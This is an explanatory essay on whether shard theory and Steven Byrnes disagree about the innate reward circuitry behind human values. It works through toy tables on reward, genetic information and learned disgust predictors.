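# Crude or specific innate reward: is the dispute between shard theory and Steven Byrnes about facts or words?

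## Two accounts of where human values come from

Shard theory is an account of how people come by their values, meaning whatever steers their decisions, from a liking for apple juice to loyalty to a friend. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who both work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), set it out in September 2022 in *The shard theory of human values*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. They hold that people learn their values within a lifetime, and that the genome supplies the learning process and some fairly simple rewards. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*), began publishing his own account in early 2022, in a series of posts called *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He also thinks that most of the brain learns from experience, but he thinks that compassion, spite and the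 habit of following norms grow out of innate circuits in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, two small regions deep in the brain.

The two accounts may not disagree as plainly as they seem to here, since their authors report few differences over the neuroscience. They also use mostly the same terms, which need explaining first.

### Reward, credit and a model of the world

Both accounts draw on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, a signal called reward scores the result, and a learning rule changes the program to make whatever came before a high reward more likely next time. The rule that issues the reward is separate from the program that learns. Byrnes (2022, revised 2026), in *Two subsystems*, points out that the same learning algorithm can get very good at chess or Go, depending on the reward signal and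 the data it receives.

Reward carries little information, though. A baby who has just tasted sugar has also, in the last few seconds, waved an arm, stared at something red and made a noise, and the reward doesn't indicate what led to the sugar. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of those thoughts and actions the reward strengthens, and it can be quite unsophisticated. *Shard Theory*, an overview from a research group called Team Shard, suggests one possible rule: take everything the brain computed over the last thirty seconds, subtract whatever was already running just before that, and strengthen the rest. This rule will strengthen many pointless twitches. But twitches do not reliably lead to more sugar, so over many episodes they gain little, or survive as tics, while the computations that do lead to sugar keep getting stronger.

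The last piece is the world model, the learned concepts and expectations a person uses to understand the world. It includes the knowledge that juice comes in pouches and that a pouch behind the sofa still exists. Nothing in it is good or bad in itself. It can predict that a plan will lead to juice without making the person want the juice.

### Shard theory and the baby with the juice

Pope and Turner start from three assumptions about the brain. First, the cortex, the large folded outer part that handles perception, language and planning, starts out roughly random. Genes may fix its large-scale layout, but experience mostly shapes its local connections. Second, the brain does self-supervised learning, which means that it constantly predicts what it is about to perceive and corrects itself when the prediction fails. This requires no teacher or reward, because what the brain perceives next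 is the right answer. Third, the brain does reinforcement learning, using a reward system hardcoded by the genome. On this view, the brain builds its world model through prediction and its values through reward.

Pope and Turner's example is a baby and a pouch of juice. At first the baby's cortex issues more or less random commands, and by luck some juice ends up on the tongue. Taste receptors detect the sugar and an innate reward circuit fires. (A circuit is innate, or "hardcoded" in their terms, if its rule for issuing reward or penalty comes from the genome and not from experience.) Credit assignment then strengthens whatever was going on in the baby's head just beforehand, including seeing a pouch and stretching out an arm. After a few such episodes the baby has a small habit of grabbing a pouch when one is in front of it.

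Meanwhile, learning from prediction has been improving the baby's world model, which eventually contains something like a juice pouch, an object that still exists when the baby looks away. The thoughts that lead to sugar can now involve that concept. The baby turns round for a pouch behind it, or later toddles to the room where the pouches are. When the sugar arrives, credit assignment strengthens the turning and the toddling too. By then many influences on the child's decisions favour getting juice, and Pope and Turner call them collectively a juice shard. A shard is active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. Once the child can plan, the juice shard adds weight to plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, and may count against plans that won't.

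The innate circuit played a tiny part in this. It responded to sugar on the tongue and cannot recognise a pouch. Yet the child ends up wanting juice, rather than wanting the circuit to fire. The Team Shard overview makes the same point with heroin. People know that heroin would strongly activate their reward circuitry, but relatively few take it, because they can foresee the harm it would do to everything else they care about.

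*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, applies the same explanation to friendship. A person's reward centre activates at the sight of a friend's smile. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet up or telling a joke, and a contextual influence in favour of the friendship forms. What triggers the reward is less clear here than in the juice example, where a taste receptor can detect sugar. A friend's smile might be rewarding because of its shape, in which case a stranger's smile should be about as rewarding. Or it might be rewarding because it is a friend's, but nobody is born able to recognise their friends.

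### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain according to which parts learn from scratch. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2022, revised 2026) says a part learns from scratch if its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's life. A new flash drive is similar, because nobody can get anything useful out of it before putting something in. Byrnes thinks the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum learn from scratch. He calls them the Learning Subsystem and estimates that they make up more than 90% of the brain by volume. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, and it works from birth. He allows for minor exceptions in both groups.

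None of this makes the cortex a blank slate. The genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between regions and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes says that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms would still count as learning from scratch. Something learned can also be innate in the everyday sense. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can innately recognize a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, guided by that innate standard, and anyone watching would rightly call its singing an instinct.

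Byrnes borrows the programmers' term "business logic" for the contents of the Steering Subsystem. In software, it means the part of a program that directly implements particular requirements, such as which forms a company must attach to a tax return in which state. The genome needs rules like these. When an animal is cold, it gets goosebumps. When certain cues suggest a precipice, the Steering Subsystem sends out specific alarm signals. When the animal is underfed, the subsystem produces a feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and cuts back on growth and fertility. Some of these rules bypass learning altogether. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run.

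The rules that matter most here are those that send signals, above all reward, to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes sees the human cortex and the squirrel cortex as vaguely similar learning machines. He thinks humans learn to do useful human things and squirrels learn to do useful squirrel things mainly because their Steering Subsystems reward different things, such as high social status for humans and burying nuts in autumn for squirrels. He says this is an oversimplification. He calls the components of the reward rule innate drives, and distinguishes them from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which also depend on learned concepts.

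Byrnes's evidence for the division comes partly from newborns. If the cortex has to learn everything, whatever a newborn does competently must come from somewhere else, and he cites Blumberg and Adolph, who claimed in 2023 that cortical control of eye, face, head and limb movements is absent at birth. But he warns that he can't tell which experiments on newborns to trust, after finding the disputed claim that newborns imitate a stuck-out tongue repeated as solid fact in two respected books. Newer support comes from atlases of the cells in the mouse brain. Chen and Macosko (2026) review them in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* and report that deep regions like the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum consist of many copies of largely the same types. They interpret this to mean that one part of the brain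 grows by replication, to hold more learning, and another grows by adding specialized parts for particular innate jobs.

That fits Byrnes's picture, but the paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and it uses Byrnes's terms and even the business-logic analogy, so its interpretation is hardly an independent discovery of the same idea. The cell counts do suggest a lot of innate detail in the steering regions, but they don't show what the detail is for. Swallowing alone requires a precise sequence of contractions in dozens of muscles, coordinated with breathing, and a brainstem could be full of intricate machinery of that kind and still produce only a few simple social rewards. Chen and Macosko list compassion and social bonding among the innate drives, but the atlases alone can't establish that.

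Pope and Turner share Byrnes's assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, and cite his post on the subject, so their dispute with him is not the usual one between nature and nurture. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind contains many evolved modules, to disagree strongly with that assumption. If they are right, that would undermine both shard theory and Byrnes's account.

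### "Crude" reward and innate compassion

The dispute begins with a sentence in the summary of Pope and Turner's post. They write that human values are heuristics that become active in particular contexts and are "bootstrapped from crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry", not "an incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives". Bootstrapping here means building something elaborate from a simple start, as the baby does in getting from sugar to a plan for reaching the kitchen. The Team Shard overview describes the starting point more bluntly, saying that the innate circuits detect at most simple regularities in the senses, so they have to reinforce "blindly".

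The abstract of Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint whose first version dates from 2024, places in the Steering Subsystem a suite of innate reactions and drives "upstream of compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following, the sense of justice, and much more". In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, his announcement of the revised series, Byrnes goes further and traces every human desire, directly or indirectly, to the innate reward function. In support, he observes that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement, will make random moves forever if its reward is fixed at zero, and will certainly not start pursuing justice.

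Byrnes uses the word "upstream" carefully. The innate drive he relates to altruism is some circuitry that helps explain why most people sometimes find altruistic acts motivating in themselves. He says explicitly that he does not mean the concept of altruism, which people learn. As part of his case, he points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer quiz questions about honour and fairness correctly but are not moved by either. This is a decent argument that understanding ethics doesn't by itself make anyone care about it, even if Byrnes draws partly on sociopaths he has known personally. But it doesn't show how elaborate whatever sociopaths lack is. Pope and Turner could accept the MuZero point as it stands, since their theory also ultimately derives every value from reward.

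Byrnes also acknowledges a difficulty for the social circuits he proposes. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), he asks how a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem could react to an insult from an acquaintance. The victim's understanding of the acquaintance, the language and the insult was all learned, and the genome could not have encoded where in the cortex that understanding would end up. Turner raises much the same point as a reason to doubt that the genome can specify such reactions directly. Byrnes answers that innate circuits can read the output of learned predictors, which are circuits that experience has trained to forecast innate signals.

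Suppose such a circuit exists, with a simple rule fixed by the genome, and in an adult it fires at the thought of a friend in distress because of what the adult has learned. Is this circuit crude or specific? Pope and Turner might be able to accept it and keep every claim they have made, or they might have to give up the claim that set their theory apart. If they can keep every claim, could a neuroscientist or psychologist observe anything that would show whether shard theory or Byrnes is right?

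## What "crude", "specific" and "hardcoded" can mean

"Crude" could describe at least five properties of the circuit that fires at the thought of a friend in distress. A circuit can easily be crude in one respect and specific in another.

Most readers probably take "crude" to mean that the circuit follows a simple rule, such as "issue reward when there is sugar on the tongue", rather than one with forty conditions and a list of exceptions. Whether a rule counts as simple depends on what it is compared with, and the two sides have used different comparisons. Turner calls the innate machinery "relatively simple", and explains in a footnote that he means simple compared with a hypothetical innate circuit for detecting high status. Byrnes compares it with what people end up wanting. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory from behaviour genetics, he guesses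 that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program), while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. By that standard, Byrnes also thinks that fairly simple rewards produce very complicated desires, though thousands of lines is still far more than rules for sugar, warmth and pain would need.

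That total could come from one long rule or several hundred short ones, so it doesn't determine the number of circuits. The complicated set of drives that Pope and Turner reject could consist entirely of simple drives.

Circuits can also differ in their inputs. Some receive only signals from the senses and the body, such as sweetness or a falling temperature. Others might also receive signals whose meaning depends on learning. This difference matters to Turner because the genome can fix in advance where the nerve fibres from the eye will run. He readily accepts an innate cute-face detector that takes its input from the retina and triggers reward. He doubts that the genome could specify a similar connection to a learned concept, because the concept's location is not predictable.

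The firing condition is the set of situations or thoughts in which a circuit becomes active in a developed brain, and it can be more or less selective. Under Turner's demanding standard, a circuit that detects thoughts of death has to fire when, and only when, the person is thinking about death. A circuit that also fired at loud noises and bad smells would fail, however useful it was to the animal.

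Finally, "specific" may describe what a circuit is for. Evolution may have selected it for one particular job, or the effect that interests us may be a by-product of something else. Biologists call a trait an adaptation if selection shaped it for its present use, and an exaptation if selection shaped it for some other use or for none. In a reply under their post, one of shard theory's two authors wrote that they reject the view that a large part of how people form values is genetically predetermined in a complicated way, so that values are "more like adaptations and less like exaptations".

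### Four circuits compared

The easiest case is a sugar detector, the standard example of a crude reward. Its rule is short, its input comes from the tongue, and the same circuit responds to juice, honey and ripe fruit. But it is fairly selective in an adult, firing at sweet things in the mouth, though artificial sweeteners also trigger it. Its obvious function is to get an animal to eat food with energy in it, which is about as specific as a circuit's function can be.

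Suppose the friend's smile in CHAI's example is rewarding because of an innate smile detector that takes its input from the eyes. Its rule must be longer than the sugar rule, because a taste receptor only has to bind the right kind of molecule, whereas a smile looks different on every face, from every angle and in every light. The added complexity doesn't make the circuit better at picking out friends, and its function isn't clear from what it does. Selection might have favoured it because it helped adults form alliances, or only because it kept infants looking at the people who fed them.

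In imprinting, a duckling attaches itself to something nearby soon after hatching and follows it from then on. The innate trigger seems to be loose, roughly "a large moving thing that stays close", and young birds have imprinted on humans. Yet the older duckling follows one individual and ignores others that would have served just as well on the first day. That selectivity comes from what the duckling has learned about its mother rather than from the innate trigger. Imprinting is therefore crude in its trigger but specific in its result and in its function, which is to keep the duckling near its mother.

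The last example is the kind of circuit that Byrnes needs. Suppose its rule is "issue a penalty when this incoming signal is strong", and the signal comes from a learned predictor. In one adult, experience has made the signal strong at the thought of a friend in distress. In another, it may also be strong at the thought of an injured horse. The rule is the same in both people and no longer than the sugar rule, but a full description of when it fires would have to include much of what each person has learned. We also can't infer the rule's function from the rule itself. Evolution might have selected it because it made parents respond to crying infants, in which case concern for friends is a by-product, or because it made people care about their allies.

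The number of circuits is a property of the whole collection, so the table below instead shows how much one circuit of each kind would cover.

| Circuit | Rule | How much one circuit covers | Inputs | When it fires in an adult | Selected function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar detector | Very simple | All sweet foods | Taste | Sweetness in the mouth, real or artificial | Finding food with energy |
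| Smile detector | Fairly complicated | Smiles only; tears or frowns need other circuits | Sight | Smiles, whoever is smiling | Unclear |
| Duckling imprinting | Simple | Whichever individual is nearby | Mostly sight, early in life | The older duckling follows one individual, through learning | Staying near the mother |
| Simple rule with a learned input | Very simple | Possibly very many situations | A learned signal | Depends on the person's experience | Unclear |

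The rules in the first and last rows are equally simple, but their firing conditions are very different. This matters for the Team Shard overview's claim that innate circuits have to reinforce "blindly". A simple rule is blind to friends, insults and promises only if its inputs come straight from the senses. If an input is learned, the circuit can respond to any of them without a more complex rule. So inferring crude firing conditions from the simplicity of the genome's rules requires assuming that the rules' inputs come straight from the senses.

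Pope and Turner don't seem to mean that the rewards are few or purposeless, either. A reader who was unsure what their post was denying suggested they meant that human values come from a general learning algorithm plus "a bunch of evolutionary nudges", some perhaps a little hackish, towards things like friendship, eating when hungry and avoiding what is disgusting. One of the two called this an excellent guess and, as far as he could tell, correct. A nudge towards friendship is a circuit with a social function, and most of the paraphrase fits Byrnes's view too.

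### What Turner means by direct specification

"Hardcoded" comes from programming. A programmer who types a tax rate into the code, instead of having the program look it up, has hardcoded the rate. The word suggests that the genome contains an entry for the thing in question, and it plainly has no entry for a habit of thought. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this problem in the discussion of Turner's 2022 post on what the genome can and cannot specify. He wrote that what one person considers a roundabout method, another may consider direct specification, and that he found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Pope and Turner's views or only with how they put them.

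Later in the same discussion, Turner gave a fuller definition of direct specification, using the sunk-cost fallacy as his example. The fallacy is persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it, such as sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. By his definition, the genome directly specifies this bias if it specifies circuitry that will eventually fire in sunk-cost situations and so influence the decision. He does not call it direct specification if the genome only lays out the brain's large-scale wiring, the learning process, some reward circuitry and settings such as how fast each region learns, and a brain built that way ends up with the bias.

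Turner thinks a trait can develop in nearly everyone without being directly specified. For example, in the first area of the cortex to receive visual signals, people reliably develop cells that respond to edges at particular angles. He thinks the brain learns these edge detectors because they are useful for seeing, just as artificial vision networks learn to detect curves without being programmed to. He calls such traits "indirectly specified, in conjunction with the requisite environmental data".

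The definition works well enough for edge detectors but badly for the circuit in the last row of the table. The genome specifies that circuit, which will eventually fire when a friend is in distress and influence what the person does, so on a literal reading this is direct specification. But the circuit responds to friends only because of what the person has learned, and Turner's purpose was to separate what the genome lays down from what learning adds. Given that purpose, the specification counts as indirect. Turner acknowledged that he should have been more explicit, and the definition is least clear about the circuits Byrnes proposes.

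A further difficulty goes back to a 1950s argument about animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz had treated the pecking of newly hatched chicks as innate. Daniel Lehrman objected, citing research by Zing-Yang Kuo that traced the pecking to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. He argued that calling a behaviour innate adds nothing to an understanding of how it develops. Turner cites this argument to support his scepticism about what the genome can reach, but it also creates a problem for his own distinction. If pecking doesn't count as hardcoded because it has a developmental history, a sugar detector may not count either, since that has to grow too. Turner can reply that growing and learning are different processes, and Byrnes's idea of learning from scratch would help him explain the difference. But then "directly specified" means something like "built without much learning", which is a matter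 of degree.

### Fixing the encoding

Another commenter thought that the definition could not work in any form, because one thing specifies another only under some encoding, and without a fixed encoding anything can specify anything. The commenter was probably Vanessa Kosoy, since the comment draws on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory that she and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, according to AXRP's *14* (2022), a podcast interview with her.

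The number 7 specifies the full text of *Hamlet* to a reader whose code book lists *Hamlet* as item 7, but all of the information is in the code book. For a genome, the code book is whatever turns DNA into an adult. If we count the chemistry of the egg cell, the womb and eighteen years in Lyon, then a person's genome specifies fluent French. If we count nothing besides the DNA, the genome doesn't even specify a taste bud, because DNA does very little by itself. The commenter drew the opposite conclusion to Turner's about reliable learning, arguing that if human brains reliably converge on some algorithm, the genome in effect specifies it.

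The commenter's first suggested replacement is the conditional description length, written *K(B|A)*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs *B* when given *A* as input. If *A* is a novel and *B* is the same novel in capital letters, *K(B|A)* is tiny, because "capitalise everything" is a short program. If *B* is an unrelated novel, having *A* hardly helps, and *K(B|A)* is about as long as the shortest description of *B* alone. With this measure, one asks how much more information it would take to describe a circuit, given the genome, instead of whether the genome specifies the circuit.

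Describing a whole brain might take an enormous amount of information. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* estimates that the brain's connections hold roughly 10^14 bytes, assuming 10^14 synapses with about four bits each for the strength of the connection and four for the choice of which cells to connect. The human genome has 3.1 billion base pairs of two bits each, or less than 10^9 bytes. Knowing the genome can shorten the description of the brain by at most about the length of the genome. So if the connections follow few regularities, the genome accounts for less than one part in 100,000 of the information in them. But 10^14 bytes is an estimate of storage, and the shortest description could be much smaller if a pattern repeats across the cortex.

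The measure is more useful when applied to when a single circuit fires. Given the genome and a fixed account of how cells grow, it should take little extra information to describe when the sugar detector fires, but it would take a lot to describe when the rule with the learned input fires, because the description has to identify this particular person's idea of a friend. This seems a better way to describe the two cases than calling each "direct" or "indirect".

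The value of *K(B|A)* still depends on the programming language, so it doesn't entirely remove the encoding problem. Switching languages changes the value by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for an object the size of a brain but can easily exceed the length of a small circuit's whole description. No general procedure can compute the shortest program, so researchers would have to estimate its length.

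### Two genomes and two homes

The commenter's other proposal starts from a function *f* that takes a genome *g* and an environment *e* and gives the resulting brain, *f(g, e)*. A second function, *h*, picks out one property of that brain, such as whether the person has a certain bias. One can then ask how much information about that property the genome carries and how much the environment carries.

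In a toy case, one genome builds a working sugar detector and the other doesn't, while one home has juice and the other has none. The property is whether the child wants juice at age five, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | Juice at home | No juice at home |
|---|---|---|
| Working sugar detector | 1 | 0 |
| No sugar detector | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Suppose that all four combinations are equally common. A quarter of children then want juice, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about any one child. That uncertainty falls to zero if we learn that the child has no detector, but rises to one bit if we learn that the child has one, because the chance of wanting juice is then even. On average 0.5 bits remain, so the genome carries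 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about the desire for juice. The same calculation for the home gives 0.31. The remaining 0.19 bits belong to neither, because they are available only to someone who knows both the genome and the home.

If nine homes in ten had juice and nothing else changed, the genome would carry 0.76 bits about the desire for juice and the home only 0.09. If every home had juice, the figures would be 1 and 0, and the desire would look entirely genetic. The figures describe a population, so they change with the share of homes that have juice, even though no child's brain works differently from before.

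This is a serious limitation for this dispute, which is mostly about things that nearly everyone has. If all children had a working sugar detector, the genome would carry no information about which of them wanted juice, even though none of them would want it without the detector. Compassion raises the same problem to the extent that it is universal. If we compared a wider range of genomes, including those of squirrels, the genome would carry plenty of information about who buries nuts. But we would then also attribute to the genome every other difference between a squirrel and a person, including the ability to learn a language.

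The commenter also suggested asking whether a trait is harder to change through the genome or the environment, and measuring the difficulty by the fraction of possible genomes or environments that give the desired result. In the toy case, the answer varies from child to child. For a child with a detector but no juice at home, one of the two homes would produce the desire, but neither genome would. For a child with juice at home but no detector, only a change of genome would work. A child with neither would need both changes.

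Unlike the word "hardcoded", these measures can make clear whether differences in genes go with differences in a trait, in a stated population and range of environments, but they can't show how the genome has its effect. The table above fits shard theory's explanation, in which a sugar detector reinforces whatever led to the juice. It would fit equally well if the genome somehow built a detector for the thought of juice, which needed some early experience of juice before it would work. Turner would call the juice-thought detector direct specification and the sugar detector's effect on wanting juice indirect specification.

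Real traits pose the same problem. When a reader objected that twin studies find genetic influence on people's biases, shard theory's side replied that mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, and hardly anyone thinks the genome contains mathematics. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, and people might happen to use those regions for mathematics.

Another commenter proposed the stricter test of looking for a gene whose only observable effect is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Such a gene would indicate fine-grained genetic control over that concept, whatever the mechanism. Pope agreed that genes can make people more or less inclined to seek power, but wrote that he and Turner were asking "how the genome accomplishes the feats it clearly manages". They hope to use a similar mechanism to shape the values of AI systems, whose learned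 concepts are also hard to locate, and they can't learn that mechanism from a correlation between genes and ambition.

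## How an innate circuit can respond to learned predictions

Byrnes has proposed a mechanism of the kind Pope was asking about. The genome builds an innate circuit that responds to, say, foul tastes, and a second circuit that learns from experience to predict when the first will respond. This prediction feeds back to the innate circuit and can trigger it even when there is nothing in the mouth. The genome therefore doesn't have to specify which connections in the cortex encode the thought of a rotten egg.

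### Three things called disgust

Byrnes uses disgust as an example. A reader comparing the two theories wrote that in shard theory the genome can hardcode only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli, while Byrnes puts complex drives such as disgust into the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes replied that this was confused, and that he more or less agreed with shard theory's limit on what the genome can hardcode. He then distinguished three things that people call disgust.

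Disgust involves a reaction, a concept and a set of triggers. The reaction is a somewhat involuntary set of muscle movements and the feelings that go with them. Byrnes thinks it is innate, and he had heard that there are two such reactions, with different facial expressions. The concept of disgust belongs to the learned world model and differs between people and cultures. English speakers, for example, have a single concept for both reactions. The triggers are the situations, beliefs and expectations that bring the reaction on. Someone who hears "I'm gonna lick my armpit" may feel disgust, even though people have no innate beliefs about licking armpits.

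Byrnes thinks that people learn these triggers within a lifetime and that the brain stores them in the Learning Subsystem, but not quite in the world model. He compares the store to a head in machine learning, a small trained attachment that takes a large model's internal activity as input and produces one particular output. The disgust head would produce a single number for how much disgust the current thought should produce. The world model can represent armpits without this head, just as a person can understand that other people hate coriander without disliking it themselves.

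### Learning what to find disgusting

Byrnes calls such an attachment a Thought Assessor, and it works as a learned predictor. His post *Intro to brain like AGI safety 4 the short term predictor* introduces the idea with a simpler case. Someone who spends a lot of time on golf courses hears a shout of "Fore!" and often gets hit in the face half a second later. Eventually the shout alone makes them flinch.

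A predictor that can learn this needs three connections. The first is a context input, which can carry almost any activity in the brain, including activity unrelated to golf balls. The second is an output, which in this case triggers the flinch. The third is an input for a ground-truth signal, here from the blow itself, which shows afterward what the output should have been. Ground truth is more informative than reward because it shows in which direction to correct the output. A penalty shows only that something went wrong, so the learner has to find a better response by trial and error. Byrnes expects evolution to have used the faster learning from ground truth wherever a suitable signal existed.

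The genome could instead hardwire a flinch to any shape that grows rapidly in the field of view, and Byrnes thinks an animal can have both this flinch and a learned one. The hardwired flinch works from birth, but the learned one can pick up cues that no ancestor met, such as the low ceiling of a particular cave, and can use learned concepts, such as the knowledge that you are playing golf.

In biological terms, Byrnes has in mind a connection between cells that strengthens or weakens depending on the activity and timing of the context, the output and the ground truth. A simple formula with the same three ingredients is:

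change in weight = learning rate × (ground truth − prediction) × input

A weight is the strength of the connection from one input to the predictor. The predictor multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results to get the prediction. If the prediction was too low, the weights of the active inputs rise, and if it was too high, they fall. The weights of inactive inputs don't change.

Suppose a toddler's disgust predictor has two inputs. One is active when she thinks of something going into her mouth, the other when she thinks of stale sweat. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5. The ground truth is 1 when her innate circuit detects something foul and 0 when it detects ordinary food. She chews a sweaty sock, eats a banana, chews the sock again and then eats some toast.

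| Trial | Mouth input | Sweat input | Prediction | Ground truth | Mouth weight afterwards | Sweat weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sock | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. Banana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3. Sock | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 4. Toast | 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.625 |

The predictor forecasts 0 for the first sock, so the error is 1 and both weights rise by 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. Eating and sweat now count equally as signs of disgust. For the banana, the predictor forecasts 0.5 but nothing foul arrives, so the mouth weight drops by half while the sweat weight doesn't change. By the end, food in the mouth is a weak sign of disgust and sweat is a strong one.

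Some years later her brother announces that he is going to lick his armpit. Because it is his tongue, suppose the mouth input is active at only half strength. Byrnes assumes a similar partial overlap between thinking of your own stomach getting punched and thinking of someone else's. The prediction is 0.188 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 1, or about 0.72. The thought of eating another banana gives only 0.19. She has never tasted an armpit, but the thought of one has enough in common with the sock to produce a strong forecast. A real predictor would have an enormous number of inputs, and Byrnes thinks it could be far more sophisticated than this formula.

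### The line back to the innate circuit

In Byrnes's model, the forecast travels along a fixed line to the innate circuit. This is how he answers Turner's point that the genome cannot contain information about where a learned concept will be stored. The genome has to specify a bundle of fibres from the cortex to the predictor, a line carrying the ground truth up from the innate circuit, and a line carrying the forecast back down. It can do so without any information about what each fibre in the bundle will come to represent. The idea of an armpit may involve one set of cortical cells in the girl and a completely different set in her brother. In each of them, the learning rule strengthens whichever fibres are active shortly before he or she encounters something foul.

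So the genome can fix the meaning of the output line in advance, because the ground truth determines that meaning. Byrnes suggests, for instance, that the same small group of amygdala cells might correspond to goosebumps in everybody, while each person learns a different set of patterns that activate it.

Byrnes thinks the brain has perhaps hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for tears, stress hormones, a sweet taste and so on, and he calls their combined output a scorecard. A thought can be about almost anything, but the scorecard always has the same entries in the same places, so evolution can build circuits that rely on that format. He gives the example of someone who has learned to associate the idea of kittens shivering in cold rain with crying. The cells that represent the kittens help that person recognise and reason about wet kittens, but they also provide a way to produce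 tears on demand.

The innate circuit uses other information besides the forecast. *Two subsystems* describes separate routes for the senses, with taste reaching both a learning area of the cortex and an innate processing centre in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Rotten meat on the tongue can therefore disgust someone who has learned nothing about meat. The circuit also receives information about pain, hunger and other bodily needs, so a forecast of a salty taste can count more in favour of a thought when the body is short of salt.

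After combining these inputs, the circuit can release hormones, move muscles and issue reward or penalty. A large enough penalty makes the brain drop the current thought and come up with another. If the girl briefly considers copying her brother, the forecast sets off a little of the reaction she would have to the real thing, and she drops the idea.

Byrnes works through a similar case in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, where a small child is afraid of strangers. Innate detectors register a nearby adult, and the default response is fear. At the first meeting, the child's predictors make no prediction, so the child gets scared, and that fear serves as ground truth for training them. At the second meeting, they predict fear immediately, but the stranger stays and plays, and nothing bad happens. Innate circuitry eventually ends the fear, which corrects the prediction. By the third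 meeting, they predict a relaxed, playful time, and this prediction outweighs the default. The innate detectors respond to an adult at all three meetings, and only the prediction changes. Byrnes offers this as practice in using the model and doesn't feel strongly that it happens in humans.

Byrnes describes the relation between forecast and direct evidence as a switch. When the innate circuit has no direct evidence, it passes the forecast on as if it were true, which he calls defer-to-predictor mode. For example, someone about to eat a cracker starts to salivate because a predictor forecast saliva. When direct evidence arrives, it overrides the forecast. If food is in the stomach and there aren't enough digestive enzymes, the circuit triggers the release of more, whatever the predictor's output. If it has been triggering their release for a long time and no food has come, it stops.

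### Where the reward circuit ends

The innate part of disgust could follow a very short rule, such as "if the taste or smell is foul, or the forecast is above 0.5, gag and issue a penalty". A newborn and a grandmother could have the same rule, but the grandmother's might also fire at a hair in the soup or a borrowed toothbrush because of what she has learned.

If the reward circuit consists only of the cells whose connections the genome fixes, the forecast is an outside input, like the signal from the tongue, and the circuit is crude in the sense that its rule is simple. If the circuit also includes the predictor, it is highly selective, but experience has shaped much of it, so we can't call all of it innate. If a disease destroyed a patient's predictor but spared her brainstem, she would still gag on rotten meat but would feel nothing at the armpit announcement. Her reward circuit would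 be intact under the narrow definition and badly damaged under the wide one, even though we would agree about the state of every cell in her brain.

Byrnes mostly uses the narrow boundary. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* centres the reward function around the hypothalamus and brainstem, and his predictors sit in the Learning Subsystem. Either boundary is reasonable, as long as it stays the same throughout an argument. If we call the reward "hardcoded" because the narrow circuit is, and "specific" because the wide circuit is, we will conclude that the genome contains a list of disgusting things, which neither side believes.

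Asking about the signal instead of the cells doesn't help much, because the main signal in Byrnes's model combines two things that textbook reinforcement learning keeps separate. One is reward, and the other is the value function, the program's learned estimate of future reward. The signal resembles reward when the innate circuit has direct evidence, and it resembles value when the circuit is passing on a forecast. Byrnes calls it "some weird mixture of value function and reward function". Even the cases with direct evidence can start with a thought. Someone lying alone in bed can remember something funny and laugh, and Byrnes thinks the laughter brings a real innate reward.

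Neither boundary fits one possible arrangement. A commenter suggested that the genome might set some of a predictor's starting weights, so that a newborn could flinch a little from birth and improve with practice. Byrnes would bet against this in humans, though he mentions a 2020 study of fruit flies by Li and colleagues as a possible example. He also thinks it would matter little, since nearly all the information in the adult network would still come from learning. He seems right about how much the genome would contribute, but the predictor itself would be partly innate, so even the narrow boundary would have to divide it.

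Where we draw the boundary does not affect how many lines run from predictors to innate circuits, or how elaborate those circuits' rules are. A brainstem with a single line for foul tastes would still differ from one with a thousand lines and a separate rule for each.

### What the predictors can get wrong

The mechanism works only for things that innate circuitry can detect without help from the learned world model, because something innate has to supply the ground truth. A predictor can learn that a certain remark will be followed by a racing heart, but it can't learn to forecast injustice as such, because no innate signal marks when an injustice has occurred. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of imagining that another person is looking at a saxophone. His Steering Subsystem can't use that information, but it can respond if the other person seems stressed,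 because it already has signals for stress.

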